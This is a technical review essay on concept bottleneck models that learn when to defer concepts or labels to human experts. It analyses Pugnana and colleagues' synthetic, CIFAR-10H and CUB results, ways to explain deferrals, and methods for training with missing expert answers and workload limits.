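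Pugnana and colleagues argue that the full model does not rely too much on the expert by comparing it with the deferring black box. At λ = 0.15, the black box defers about 45% of labels to the expert, while the full model defers 17%. But this comparison leaves out the concepts. The full model also defers 64% of the concept values, so it defers more predictions in total, however few concepts there are.

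Pugnana and colleagues acknowledged this labour in the preprint's abstract, where they described high performance "at the cost of deferring more to humans". In the published abstract, they changed this phrase to "by deferring only when needed". The earlier wording describes the synthetic results better.

The restricted versions show what each kind of deferral contributes. The concepts-only version stays near 91% accuracy even when the oracle supplies every concept. Either the concepts do not fully determine the label, or 800 training cases were too few for the model to learn the connection. Only handing over the label can correct the remaining errors, and at λ = 0.10 this raises accuracy from 91.9% to 98.0%. At λ = 0.20, the full model still hands over 5% of labels but is no more accurate than the concepts-only version.

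Concept deferral becomes more selective as the deferral penalty λ rises. Deferring to an oracle removes an error only if the model's own prediction was wrong, so when the model defers on every concept, 100 deferrals remove between 15 and 16 concept errors, which matches its unaided error rate. At λ = 0.10, 100 deferrals remove about 20 errors, and at λ = 0.20 about 25, so the model is deferring on concepts it is more likely to get wrong. At λ = 0.30, 100 deferrals remove about 27 errors but carry the same penalty as 30 errors, so the model defers slightly too often, though a gap this small could be due to chance.

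### Cross-entropy follows the price less closely

These models used the asymmetric softmax loss. Pugnana and colleagues repeated the synthetic experiment with cross-entropy. The table compares the full model's results under the two losses, in percentages.

| λ | Concept values from the expert, asymmetric | Concept values from the expert, cross-entropy | Labels from the expert, asymmetric | Labels from the expert, cross-entropy | Labels right, asymmetric | Labels right, cross-entropy |
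|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 74 | 100 | 53 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| 0.10 | 76 | 62 | 35 | 38 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 42 | 1 | 17 | 83.8 | 95.7 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 8 | 83.0 | 90.1 |

With cross-entropy, the model departs from the rule by asking too few questions at λ = 0 and too many at λ = 0.50. At λ = 0, questions carry no penalty and the oracle is never worse than the model, yet the model predicts 26% of concept values itself and gets some of them wrong. At λ = 0.50, every 100 concept questions remove about 39 errors but carry the same penalty as 50 errors.

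At λ = 0.50, cross-entropy gets 90.1% of labels right, compared with 83.0% for the asymmetric softmax, but it does so by asking the expert questions that this λ should rule out. Cross-entropy also does surprisingly well in a fairer comparison, which holds the expert's workload roughly constant. At λ = 0.30 it reaches 95.7% accuracy with 42% of the concept values and 17% of the labels from the expert. The asymmetric softmax, at λ = 0.15, needs 64% of the concept values and 17% of the labels to reach 95.0%. So although cross-entropy is worse at limiting questions to those λ should allow, these runs do not show that it is worse at choosing which questions to ask. A hospital with a fixed number of staff hours would care more about how well the questions are chosen, since it could tune λ until the workload fits.

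Pugnana and colleagues also tried a one-versus-all loss, which treats "defer" and each possible answer as separate yes-or-no decisions. At both ends of the λ range, the model trained with this loss followed the rule more closely than the one trained with cross-entropy. It deferred on nearly every concept value at λ = 0 and on about 1% at λ = 0.50.

### CIFAR-10H: a cat and a deer with the same concepts

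The CIFAR-10H concepts are incomplete. Cats and deer, for example, have the same values for all 16 concepts, so correcting the concepts cannot distinguish them. Pugnana and colleagues expected label deferral to help here. The table shows the percentage of correct labels when there is no penalty for asking a human.

| Model at λ = 0 | Labels right |
|---|---|
| Full Deferring CBM | 98.4 |
| Deferring black box | 94.7 |
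| Label-only version | 91.9 |
| Concepts-only version | 90.7 |

The full model made 81.6% of the label predictions itself, with no measurable variation between runs. These numbers fit a simple explanation in which the oracle supplies all 16 concepts, and the model correctly names every class with a unique concept list and hands over every cat and deer. Those two classes out of ten make up about a fifth of the photographs, close to the 18.4% that the model handed over. The concepts-only version would have to guess between the two animals and would be right half the time, giving an accuracy of 81.6 + 9.2 = 90.8%, close to the measured 90.7%. For the full model to reach 98.4%, the real people would have to be right on about 91% of the photographs handed to them.

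This is good evidence that label deferral can make up for missing concepts with little human work. For every 100 photographs, the model asked a human for about 18 labels and made nearly 8 fewer errors than the concepts-only version.

The lead over the deferring black box is less convincing. When asking carries no penalty and an oracle answers, the concept bottleneck model defers on all 16 concepts for every photograph. The answers leave only one possible class, or two for a cat or deer. The black box could ask only for the label, and the real people who supplied it were sometimes wrong. The experiment therefore assumes an expert who may mistake one class for another but never makes a mistake about the broader categories those classes belong to. The lead would probably have been smaller if the same people had also answered the concept questions.

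The order reverses when the penalty for asking the expert (λ) is high. At λ = 0.5, the full model falls to 82.9%, the level of an ordinary concept bottleneck model, while the deferring black box gets 87.8%. A model that must guess between a cat and a deer has a 50% chance of being right, so asking an expert with 91% accuracy is worthwhile only while λ is below about 0.41. Above that value, the model is left with the errors caused by its missing concepts, a limitation the black box doesn't have.

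### CUB: a fallible expert on the concepts

On CUB, the expert always knows the species but makes mistakes about concepts. When λ is 0.05 or less, the model defers nearly every species decision to the expert, so accuracy is close to 100%. It defers 25.4% of species decisions at λ = 0.10 and about 11% at λ = 0.50.

The deferral rule does not easily explain the abrupt change between penalties of 0.05 and 0.10, because a task predictor trained on true CUB concept lists should rarely need to defer even at a penalty of 0.05. With 200 species, the underfitting that Pugnana and colleagues expected when deferral carries no penalty may persist at low penalties.

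Deferring on concepts made no significant difference to species accuracy. Once λ rose above 0.05, the full model and the label-only version performed about equally well. Concept accuracy levelled off near 94.9%, or almost six wrong values per bird. Pugnana and colleagues attribute the result to the expert's mistakes and conclude that deferring on concepts brings no advantage when the expert may be wrong about them.

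That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. A fallible expert can still help with concepts that the model predicts even less accurately. The experiment may also have hidden some of the benefit because its species expert was an oracle, and correcting a concept doesn't change the final prediction when the oracle then names the bird. Concept corrections could have mattered more with a species expert who made mistakes.

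The training method may also have contributed. Many CUB concepts are rare, so Pugnana and colleagues weighted the concept loss. The consistency proof covers the plain error count, in which every mistake weighs the same, so it does not guarantee that a weighted loss leads to the right deferrals.

### Experts who are right 80% or 60% of the time

The appendix reports results for every pairing of three experts on the synthetic concepts with three experts on the label. The percentages of correct labels at λ = 0.05 are below.

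| Expert on concepts | Concept values from the expert | Labels right, oracle on the label | Labels right, 80% expert on the label | Labels right, 60% expert on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 92 | 99.8 | 90.5 | 89.8 |
| 80% | 41 | 96.5 | 82.7 | 82.0 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 95.5 | 82.8 | 81.6 |

The model defers more often to more accurate experts, as it should. It defers 92% of concept values to an expert who is always right, 41% to one who is right 80% of the time, and almost none to one who is right 60% of the time. For the label, it defers about two thirds of cases to the perfect expert and 2–3% to the 80% expert. It never defers the label to the 60% expert at any deferral penalty tested.

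The top right cell is the case that best suits a concept bottleneck model. The expert alone would choose the right label only 60% of the time, and the model alone about 83%, but the expert's perfect knowledge of the concepts raises the team's accuracy to nearly 90%. Koh and colleagues had this situation in mind, where a person can judge the concepts more easily than the label.

An expert who is right 80% of the time on everything brings no such gain. The expert's answers raise concept accuracy from about 84.5% to 88.2%, but the model still gets only 82.7% of labels right. In the concepts-only version with an oracle at λ = 0.30, concept accuracy is 89.3% and label accuracy is still only 83.5%. Label accuracy begins to improve noticeably at about 94% concept accuracy and reaches about 91% at 99%. An expert who errs one time in five cannot raise concept accuracy that far, so many of the 41 answers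 per 100 concept values correct concepts without correcting the label.

The option to defer can also make the model's own predictions worse. At λ = 0.50, the full model asks none of these experts about concepts, so it predicts every concept value itself. It gets 83.9% of them right after training with an oracle, 82.5% with the 80% expert and 81.3% with the 60% expert. The label-only version, whose concept predictors never learn to defer, gets about 84.5% right. The cause may be the loss term that applies only when the expert is wrong, because it grows with both λ and the number of mistakes. Liu and colleagues' alternative, which avoids spreading extra weight over all the possible values, also gives 81.3% with the 60% expert, so it does not solve the problem. If the expert is weak and λ is high, a team may do better with an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

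Each simulated expert on the synthetic data is equally accurate on every case. Madras and colleagues proved that deferral then depends only on the model's confidence, so a confidence threshold should work just as well. The preprint does not compare the model with such a threshold, or with an ordinary concept bottleneck model in which a person answers the same number of questions, starting with the most uncertain concepts.

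Only two experts in the study could be better on some cases than on others: the simulated annotator on CUB and the group of real people who labelled CIFAR-10H. The simulated annotator's concept answers made no difference to species accuracy. On CIFAR-10H, the task predictor could learn only which classes people confuse, because the concept list is its only input. The experiments therefore give little evidence that a model can learn where a particular person is weak, which is the main attraction of learning to defer.

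### Joint training and shared encoders

On the synthetic data with oracles, joint training did not reduce the number of questions put to the expert, though in principle it could do so by skipping concepts that do not affect the label. At λ = 0.10, the expert supplied 80% of the concept values under joint training and 76% under independent training, with label accuracies of 98.2% and 98.0% respectively. Across all the values of λ tested, the two label accuracies differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. The result might be different on data where some concepts matter much more than others.

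Pugnana and colleagues also trained models whose concept predictors share an encoder that keeps learning, which breaks a condition of the consistency proof. This did no visible harm, and unaided concept accuracy rose from about 84.5% to 86.5%, presumably because the concepts benefited from shared features. At λ = 0.10, the shared model got 97.8% of labels right, with the expert supplying 71% of the concept values. The proof's conditions are sufficient for good deferral, but these runs give no reason to think they are necessary. The runs used small synthetic problems, so they provide little evidence about large image networks, where sharing an encoder matters most.

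### One price for every question

All these results use the same λ for a concept and for the task label, which makes the penalty for species deferrals on CUB look low. If λ were 0.50 for naming a bird and 0.10 for checking a concept, the oracle would name roughly one bird in nine instead of one in four, and species accuracy would fall accordingly.

Independent training makes it easy to test different penalties for asking the expert about concepts and labels, because the concept predictors from one run can be combined with the task predictor from another without retraining. Suppose the penalty on the synthetic data is 0.05 for a concept question and 0.25 for a label question. The expert would supply about 92% of the concept values and probably very few labels. Accuracy should then be close to the concepts-only version's 91%, well below the 98% the model reaches when both penalties are 0.10.

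## What a deferral can explain

When a Deferring CBM hands a decision to a birder, the birder may want to know why. According to *DeCoDe* (2025), most deferring systems rely on confidence or hidden features that users cannot interpret. *DeCoDe* bases its own deferral decisions on concepts instead. Pugnana and colleagues claim in their published abstract that the Deferring CBM can explain why it defers the final answer.

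The model lists the concepts it deferred, but a user can't trace why it deferred a particular one. The concept values only let the user trace why the model deferred the final answer.

### A sparrow in the grass

Pugnana and colleagues' main example is a CUB photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow, given to a model trained with λ = 0.10. The model deferred five of the 112 concepts to the simulated expert. Blades of grass cover part of the bird's underparts, its bill is not clearly cone-shaped, and its back is barely visible. Pugnana and colleagues compared the species predictions from three versions of the concept list.

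| Source of the concept values | Answers needed from a person | Top species prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Model for 107, expert for 5 | 5 | correct |
| Model for all 112 | 0 | wrong |
| True values for all 112 | 112 | correct, with a higher probability |

The expert's five answers together corrected a wrong prediction, but the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. An answer can change the prediction only if it differs from the value the model would have supplied, and the model would have got some of the five wrong. Running the task predictor on all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of the model's and the expert's values would show which answers were needed. If the answer about the bill turned out to be enough, the other four questions were unnecessary for naming the bird.

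No birder could reliably supply all the true values from this photograph, because CUB's labels describe the species, including parts the picture doesn't show.

Pugnana and colleagues also take the example as a sign that the model avoids asking people when they are likely to be wrong. One photograph is weak evidence for this, because the deferral rule compares average accuracies over similar cases, and the answer in any single case can be right or wrong whether or not the deferral was sensible.

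A more basic limitation of the example is that the model predicted the species itself, so there is no deferral of the final answer to explain. Pugnana and colleagues set out to test whether concepts can explain such deferrals.

### When the model defers the species too

The preprint's appendix has four more photographs. In two, the expert's concept answers clearly help. In the other two, the expert gets a few concepts wrong, including the upper tail in one and the belly colour in the other, neither of which is visible. The model also defers the species, which Pugnana and colleagues consider correct because the concept answers would not have been enough to identify the bird.

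This outcome might look worse with a real birder, because the experiment's simulated expert can be wrong about a bird's hidden belly and still name the species correctly every time.

The task predictor's only input is the list of concept values, so a reader can trace its decision to defer on the species to those values. To find out which ones matter, someone can change one value, run the task predictor again and check whether "defer" becomes a species. Testing each value on its own takes 112 runs, and testing every pair takes 6,216.

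A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision. In *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022) proposed such explanations for classifiers that decline to answer when they are too uncertain, a problem they said nobody had yet addressed. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) extended the idea to any model by fitting a simpler one to its behaviour around the rejected input. The resulting counterfactuals were short but missed more of the relevant features than explanations taken directly from the simpler model. Whether either kind helps people remained an open question. A Deferring CBM does not need the simpler model to find counterfactuals, because its task predictor already has named inputs and can be rerun directly.

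Counterfactuals could also test Pugnana and colleagues' explanation for the appendix photographs. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a fully correct concept list identifies the species in CUB. The model should therefore be unlikely to defer when the list is correct. The expert's wrong answer about the belly may have produced a list that matches no species and so led the model to defer.

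One could check this by replacing only the wrong answer with the true value. If the model then named the species, the expert's mistake was necessary for the deferral. Restoring the model's own prediction for the belly would show whether asking about the belly had made the second question necessary. If neither change made a difference, the concept values the model predicted without asking probably caused the deferral.

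### Rules for deferring a species

A counterfactual explains one decision at a time. Pugnana and colleagues suggest a more general form of explanation as future work. Researchers already use logic rules to explain which concepts lead a concept bottleneck model to a class, and the same methods could explain which concepts lead it to "defer". This is an invented rule of that kind:

IF striped chest AND brown wings AND cone-shaped beak, THEN defer the species.

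Suppose again that an incomplete concept list gives song sparrows and Lincoln's sparrows the same values, including these three. The rule then describes birds that the model cannot tell apart from their concepts, so it needs the birder's knowledge of species. A second invented rule has the same form but a different cause:

IF cone-shaped beak AND webbed feet, THEN defer the species.

If no species in the training data has both features, one of the two values is probably wrong, and the birder might do better to recheck the beak and feet than to name the species. The rule alone isn't enough to distinguish an ambiguous bird from an impossible one, so someone would have to compare the rule with the concept lists in the training data.

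The rules also leave out the expert and the penalty for asking. If the two sparrows are equally common and the birder can tell them apart 90% of the time, the model should defer only while λ is below 0.40. Above that, the first rule no longer holds, even though the concept list is the same. A full explanation would be that the concepts fit two species equally well, the birder can usually tell them apart, and the penalty for asking is low enough to justify deferring.

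A rule may also describe the network only approximately. For example, suppose the model defers on 100 birds in a test set and a set of rules predicts 90 deferrals, of which 72 are correct. The rules then miss 28 deferrals and wrongly predict 18. A user who trusted them would often be wrong about when the model defers.

Stronger guarantees are possible for simpler models. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) looks for minimum-size abductive explanations of rejections by linear models. An abductive explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other inputs are. Giving the first sparrow rule the same guarantee would require proving that the model defers for every combination of the other 109 CUB concepts. This is much harder to prove for the Deferring CBM than for a linear model because its task predictor is a three-layer network.

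### Why the model defers a concept

These methods do not work for a deferred concept, because the concept predictors on CUB take the frozen encoder's features as input rather than concepts. These features have no names, so a birder could not interpret a rule such as "defer the belly colour if feature 212 is above 0.7".

The asymmetric softmax gives rough estimates of how likely the model and the expert are to be right. A birder could learn that the model was 55% confident about the belly and that the estimate for a person was higher. But the birder couldn't tell from these numbers whether the low confidence was due to grass, deep shade, unusual plumage or doubt about the species.

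Pugnana and colleagues point out that the deferred concepts in the sparrow photograph are hard to make out. That alone may not explain why the model defers, because a hidden part can make the birder less accurate too. Collins and colleagues note that even an expert may then be unable to give a reliable answer. The invented example below uses λ = 0.10.

| Belly | Model right | Birder right | Birder's accuracy minus λ | Decision |
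|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 85% | 97% | 87% | defer |
| Hidden, but the model can infer its colour from the head | 80% | 75% | 65% | predict |
| Hidden, and the model cannot infer its colour | 60% | 75% | 65% | defer |

Hiding the belly can therefore remove the reason to defer to a human, depending on how much the model relies on seeing it.

Models trained on CUB probably often predict concepts without visible evidence for them. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level concept labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. They argue that a model can do much better than this only by predicting features typical of the species, whether or not they are visible. With the expert's help, the Deferring CBM reached about 94.9%, and its species-trained encoder is well suited to inferring features from the species.

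Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part belonging to each concept that was present and measured the change in the concept's predicted probability. In a concept embedding model, the probability fell by only 0.034 on average, which was 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area and only 0.003 more than when they blurred an unrelated part. The species prediction still changed in 19.4% of cases, so the blurring affected the model but had little effect on the concept probabilities.

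They also built a model that calculates each concept score from a single small patch of the image. Its scores did respond to blurring, but often to blurring of the wrong part. On a scale from −1 to 1, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135. The researchers located the patches behind the scores and found that the model mostly used the head to predict body, wing and tail concepts. Training on the annotations of individual photographs reduced this reliance on the head.

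Neither model can defer, so these results don't show what the Deferring CBM does, but they make the obvious reading of the sparrow photograph less certain. A concept predictor that infers belly colour from the head might defer on that concept because the head is turned away, even if the belly is clearly visible.

### Testing whether hidden parts cause deferrals

The sparrow and the four appendix photographs are not enough to settle the question, because Pugnana and colleagues chose them as illustrations. Wing and tail features are often hidden in CUB. If 40% of the concepts in a photograph were hidden, an average of two out of five concepts picked at random would be hidden.

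A count over the whole test set would be more informative. CUB records whether each of 15 body parts is visible in each photograph, and its annotators could mark a concept as not visible. Researchers could use these records to compare how often the model defers on hidden and visible features. They would need to make the comparison separately for each concept, as these invented figures for 1,000 photographs show.

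| Concept | Hidden | Deferred when hidden | Visible | Deferred when visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail pattern | 600 | 120 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Beak shape | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| Both together | 700 | 122 (17%) | 1,300 | 98 (8%) |

With all concepts combined, the model defers more than twice as often when a feature is hidden as when it is visible. But within each concept, hiding the feature makes no difference to how often the model defers. The combined difference arises because the tail pattern is both harder to predict and more often hidden.

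Even a difference within one concept could have another cause, since birds with hidden bellies may also be farther away or in poorer light. To isolate the effect of hiding the belly, researchers could blur it in photographs where it is visible and measure how much the score for "defer" rises relative to the best other score. For comparison, they would blur a random area of the same size and an unrelated body part. If hiding the belly causes deferrals, blurring it should raise the relative score for "defer" more than blurring the other areas does. Blurring the head as well would show whether the model relies on it to judge the belly.

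The model's two estimates would help to interpret the result. If the model's confidence fell, that would mean it had been using the blurred area to predict the concept. If its estimate of the birder's accuracy changed, that would mean it had been using the area to judge when the birder is reliable.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) used a similar comparison for ordinary concept predictions, masking either the region relevant to a concept or a region relevant only to other concepts. According to Saralajew and colleagues, neither mask changed concept accuracy on CUB by more than 3.5 percentage points in the two models tested.

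An artificial mask, such as a blurred or blank patch, doesn't look like grass and may itself make the model uncertain. Blurring other areas controls for part of this effect. Researchers could also compare real photographs of the same species, taken in similar light and at a similar distance, with the belly visible in some and hidden in others. If the model defers on belly colour more often when the belly is hidden, and blurring the belly has the same effect, hidden features would be a credible explanation for its deferrals.

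## Collecting expert answers and limiting the workload

The deferral cost λ accounts only for the questions a Deferring CBM defers to the expert once it is in use, not for the answers the expert has to give for training. It also sets no limit on how many questions reach the expert in a day.

### How many answers training needs

CUB's usual training set has 5,994 photographs. A birder who labeled the 112 concepts and the species in each would give 677,322 answers, and three birders would give just over two million. At 0.7 seconds per concept, the speed of the CUB crowdworkers, the concept labels alone would take one person about 130 hours. Asking about the 28 concept groups instead of single concepts cuts the total to 173,826 answers per birder.

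In the sharp-tailed sparrow example, the model asked for five concepts. At that rate, 677,322 answers would cover more than 135,000 photographs once the model is in use. The claim by Pugnana and colleagues in their preprint that the model can defer "without additional supervision" is true only where the expert's answers already exist. In their experiments, they simulated nearly all of these answers.

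Leitão and colleagues raised this objection in 2022, using the example of online fraud. Software screens thousands of purchases a day, and analysts review a small share, perhaps the hardest 5%. A team just large enough for that work can't also review a whole training set. If every analyst has to review the same purchases, a team of ten covers only a tenth as many as it would by dividing them up.

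A company that already defers cases has human answers only for the cases it sent to people. Suppose a birder has received only photographs with shaded chests and got 70% of them right. A program that fills in the missing answers may then apply the same 70% accuracy to well-lit chests, where the birder does much better. The same gap appears whenever the company wants to update the model, since the cases the model handled itself have no human answers.

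### Training when most answers are missing

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, train a deferring system on incomplete records. It has a classifier, a gating network that divides each image's probability among the classifier and the experts, and one further network per expert that learns to imitate that person's answers. Training uses expectation–maximisation, a standard method for data with gaps, which alternates between estimating the missing values and refitting the model:

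1. For each missing answer, the expert's imitation network supplies a probability for every label the expert might have given.
2. The program divides the credit for the true label. Roughly, an expert's credit is their gating probability times their chance of giving the true label, rescaled so that all the credits add up to 1.
3. The gating network learns to match the credits. The imitation networks learn from the recorded answers and the estimates, and the classifier learns from the true labels.

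Suppose the gating network starts with equal probabilities for birder A, birder B and the classifier. Birder A labelled this photograph correctly, so the true species gets a probability of 0.95 rather than 1, because the method treats recorded answers as slightly uncertain to keep the logarithms finite. Birder B never saw the photograph, but B's imitation network gives the true species a probability of 0.60, and the classifier gives it 0.35. The credits are 0.50, 0.32 and 0.18, so the gating network learns to give A a higher probability for photographs like this one.

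The estimates in step 1 also depend on the true label. If the gating network already favours an expert, the calculation shifts its estimate of that expert's missing answer towards the true label. This could make an expert with few recorded answers seem more accurate than they are.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on four datasets:

- CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 20 broad groups. Each of two simulated experts is always right on ten groups and wrong half the time on the rest.
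- The chest X-rays come with answers from one radiologist, who is right 99% of the time.
- Chaoyang contains images of colon tissue. Three pathologists labelled them, with accuracies of 91%, 87% and 99%.
- MiceBone contains microscope images of mouse bone, labelled by eight annotators who are mostly right about 85% of the time.

The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, across all levels of coverage. "Skip" means choosing only among experts who answered. "Fill in first" means completing the records with separately trained networks and then training as usual. The table shows the better of two versions of this second method.

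| Dataset | Missing answers | No answers missing | Skip | Fill in first | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 75.4 | 72.8 | 67.4 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70% | 75.4 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang, two weaker experts | 30% | 89.5 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 90.5 |
| Chaoyang, two weaker experts | 70% | 89.5 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| MiceBone | 30% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
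| MiceBone | 70% | 79.6 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 20% | – | 91.8 | 92.3 | 93.4 |

With 70% of the answers missing on CIFAR-100, the new method dropped by about 4 percentage points and the skipping method by about 8. On MiceBone, oddly, every method did better with answers missing than with none missing. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to annotators whose accuracy changed between the training and test images. With complete records, the annotator who looked best in training led another by 0.05 points but trailed that person by 3 points on the test images. The table doesn't report variation between training runs, so the smaller leads may not mean much.

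The experiments don't address Leitão and colleagues' objection about biased records, because Nguyen and colleagues deleted answers at random. In a working system, the missing answers would mostly be for cases that were easy for the model. Also, the "true" label on Chaoyang and MiceBone is a majority vote of the annotators, so the experts were evaluated against labels they had helped to set.

### Starting from fewer answers

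Using a separate imitation network for each expert takes more computation as the team grows. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) uses one network for all experts. The network takes a small set of a person's past answers and the true labels, and predicts whether that person would be right about another image. The program then fills in the person's missing answers, using the true label where the network predicts a correct answer and a random wrong label elsewhere.

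With 100 answers from each expert, the team reached 89.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.3% for a deliberately small classifier working alone. But the experts were simulated and unusually easy to learn, since each was always right about eight of the ten classes and always wrong about the other two. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a clean starting set in which a person's answers to similar images are consistently right or consistently wrong. A birder who sometimes misses stripes in poor light would not meet this requirement. When the experts knew only two classes, even the best version did 0.9 points worse than the classifier alone, a loss it could have avoided by never deferring.

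Another approach is to choose which answers to collect. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) keep a set of candidate routing rules that all fit the answers so far. For each training case, the program picks one expert at random and is more likely to query that expert if the candidate rules disagree about them. It gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to request, so that the sample stays representative. On ten datasets with simulated experts, this method matched the accuracy of querying every expert while making under 40% as many queries.

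Much of that saving comes from a limit of one query per case. With two experts, the limit alone halves the queries, and with 26 it removes 96% of them. On the datasets with two experts, a system that uses 35–40% of the queries still asks someone about 70–80% of the cases, so a single birder would be spared far less work than the reported saving. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) also requires only one person's answer per training case, and limits how many cases each person can take.

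### Setting each expert's share

Without limits on workload, a deferring system tends to send most of its cases to the best expert. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who misdiagnosed a patient on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50. Their method lets the user set a minimum and maximum share of the cases for each expert and for the classifier.

The program applies these limits between steps 2 and 3. If an expert's average credit is too high, it multiplies that expert's credit on every image by the same factor below 1, then rescales the credits on each image to sum to 1. Suppose the factor for the best pathologist is 0.4. On an image where this pathologist has a credit of 0.60, a colleague 0.30 and the classifier 0.10, the credits become 0.38, 0.47 and 0.16, so the colleague now leads. On another image, where the best pathologist has 0.90 and the others 0.05 each, the best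 pathologist's credit falls to 0.78 and is still the highest. The best pathologist thus keeps the cases on which the others are most likely to fail, as Leitão and colleagues had wanted for a system with limited staff.

The factor acts as a penalty weight that the program calculates itself. Setting such a weight by hand proved difficult. When Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss to get 20% coverage on CIFAR-100, a weight of 1 gave 0% coverage and a weight of 50 gave 100%. They narrowed the range between these weights but never found one that worked.

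The table shows how the cases were shared on Chaoyang, in percent, with half of the answers missing and a target coverage of 25%.

| | Pathologist 1 | Pathologist 2 | Pathologist 3 | Classifier | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 91 | 87 | 99 | 82 | |
| Share with no limit per person | 16.5 | 12.1 | 46.3 | 25.1 | 97.42 |
| Share with equal limits | 26.5 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 24.1 | 96.35 |

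Equal limits reduced the third pathologist's work by 43%. Nguyen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as less than 1%, but here it is 1.07 percentage points, and errors rise from 2.6 to 3.7 per 100 images. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the third pathologist's accuracy would fall under the heavier load without limits, and this can't be measured from a fixed set of recorded answers. On MiceBone, equal limits improved accuracy because they stopped the system from relying on whoever happened to look best in training.

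### A fixed price or a fixed workload

If the penalty for each question is fixed, the number of questions depends on which cases arrive, so keeping the workload fixed means changing the penalty. In this invented example, ten photographs arrive on a clear morning and ten on a foggy one. The table shows the birder's lead over the model on "striped chest" in percentage points, with the photographs sorted by that lead.

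| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear morning | 35 | 20 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Foggy morning | 43 | 40 | 37 | 35 | 30 | 22 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

At λ = 0.25, the model defers whenever the lead is above 25 points. The birder gets one question on the clear morning and five on the foggy one, and these six answers prevent 2.20 errors on average. A quota of three questions each morning also uses six answers but prevents only 1.85 errors, because it uses two of them on clear photographs where the birder adds little and leaves out two foggy ones where the birder would have helped more. To get three questions each morning without a quota, λ would have to be between 0.07 and 0.10 on the clear morning and between 0.35 and 0.37 on the foggy one.

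A fixed penalty per question makes better use of the same total labour than the quota does, provided that the birder can work five times as much on some mornings as on others. That may be fine for crowdworkers paid by the answer. A hospital with two radiologists on duty needs something closer to the quota, but applying the quota over a longer period would reduce the loss. With a quota of six questions over both mornings, the program could choose the same six photographs as it would under the fixed penalty.

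Nguyen and colleagues' results with different batch sizes are consistent with this. Their program enforces the shares within each training batch. On Chaoyang with 30% of answers missing, average accuracy rose from 87.6% with batches of 20 images to 90.5% with batches of 100. Batch size also affects training in other ways, so the quota may not explain the whole difference.

However, their limits hold only on average. After training, the gating network decides on each image separately, so the birder would still get more work on a foggy morning. A hard daily limit requires a program that tracks the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies online learning with language models and congested experts. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that keeps each person within a long-run limit while learning from incoming cases how good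 that person is.

### Applying this to concepts

These methods assign one decision per case, whereas a Deferring CBM makes 113 for each bird photograph. Imitating three birders with a separate network for each concept would require 336 networks. One network per birder with 112 outputs would need less compute, and it could use the connections between a birder's answers. For example, somebody who calls a rufous breast red will probably call a rufous belly red too.

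Those connections also make some answers less informative. Blur or shade can cause several mistakes on one photograph. If mistakes on the 28 concept groups have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, then 28 answers about one photograph reveal the birder's overall accuracy about as precisely as

28 / (1 + 27 × 0.3) ≈ 3

answers about separate photographs. But opening a new photograph takes time. Suppose that takes 10 seconds and each answer another 2. Asking about one group per photograph then yields the equivalent of 300 independent answers an hour, and asking about all 28 yields 168. Three groups per photograph yield about 420, so a sensible collection plan would ask a few questions about each of many photographs. Estimating the birder's accuracy on every concept separately would take far more answers than estimating an overall figure.

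The time spent opening a photograph also matters when the model is in use. Suppose opening it carries a penalty equivalent to 0.10 errors and each answer adds 0.02, so a single question has a penalty of 0.12. If the birder is expected to make 0.07 fewer errors than the model on the chest, 0.06 fewer on the beak and 0.05 fewer on the flanks, no question is worth asking alone. Asking all three is worthwhile, because together they prevent 0.18 errors for a penalty of 0.16. The Deferring CBM cannot find this solution because it decides on each concept separately.

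Separate quotas for each concept could make matters worse. If the model defers each of the 112 concepts on 5% of photographs, independently of the others, the birder has to open 99.7% of the photographs. The birder would open only 5% if the deferrals for every concept fell on the same photographs.

One remedy would be to train with λ = 0, so that the asymmetric softmax estimates the model's and the birder's accuracy directly, and to add the costs afterwards. For each photograph, the program would find the concepts on which the birder's lead in accuracy over the model exceeds the cost of an answer, and add up the excess. It would send the photograph to the birder only if this total exceeded the cost of opening it. To stay within a fixed number of hours, the program could rank a day's photographs by this total, allowing for how long each would take, and stop when the birder's time ran out.

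## DeCoDe: choosing between the model, the person and both

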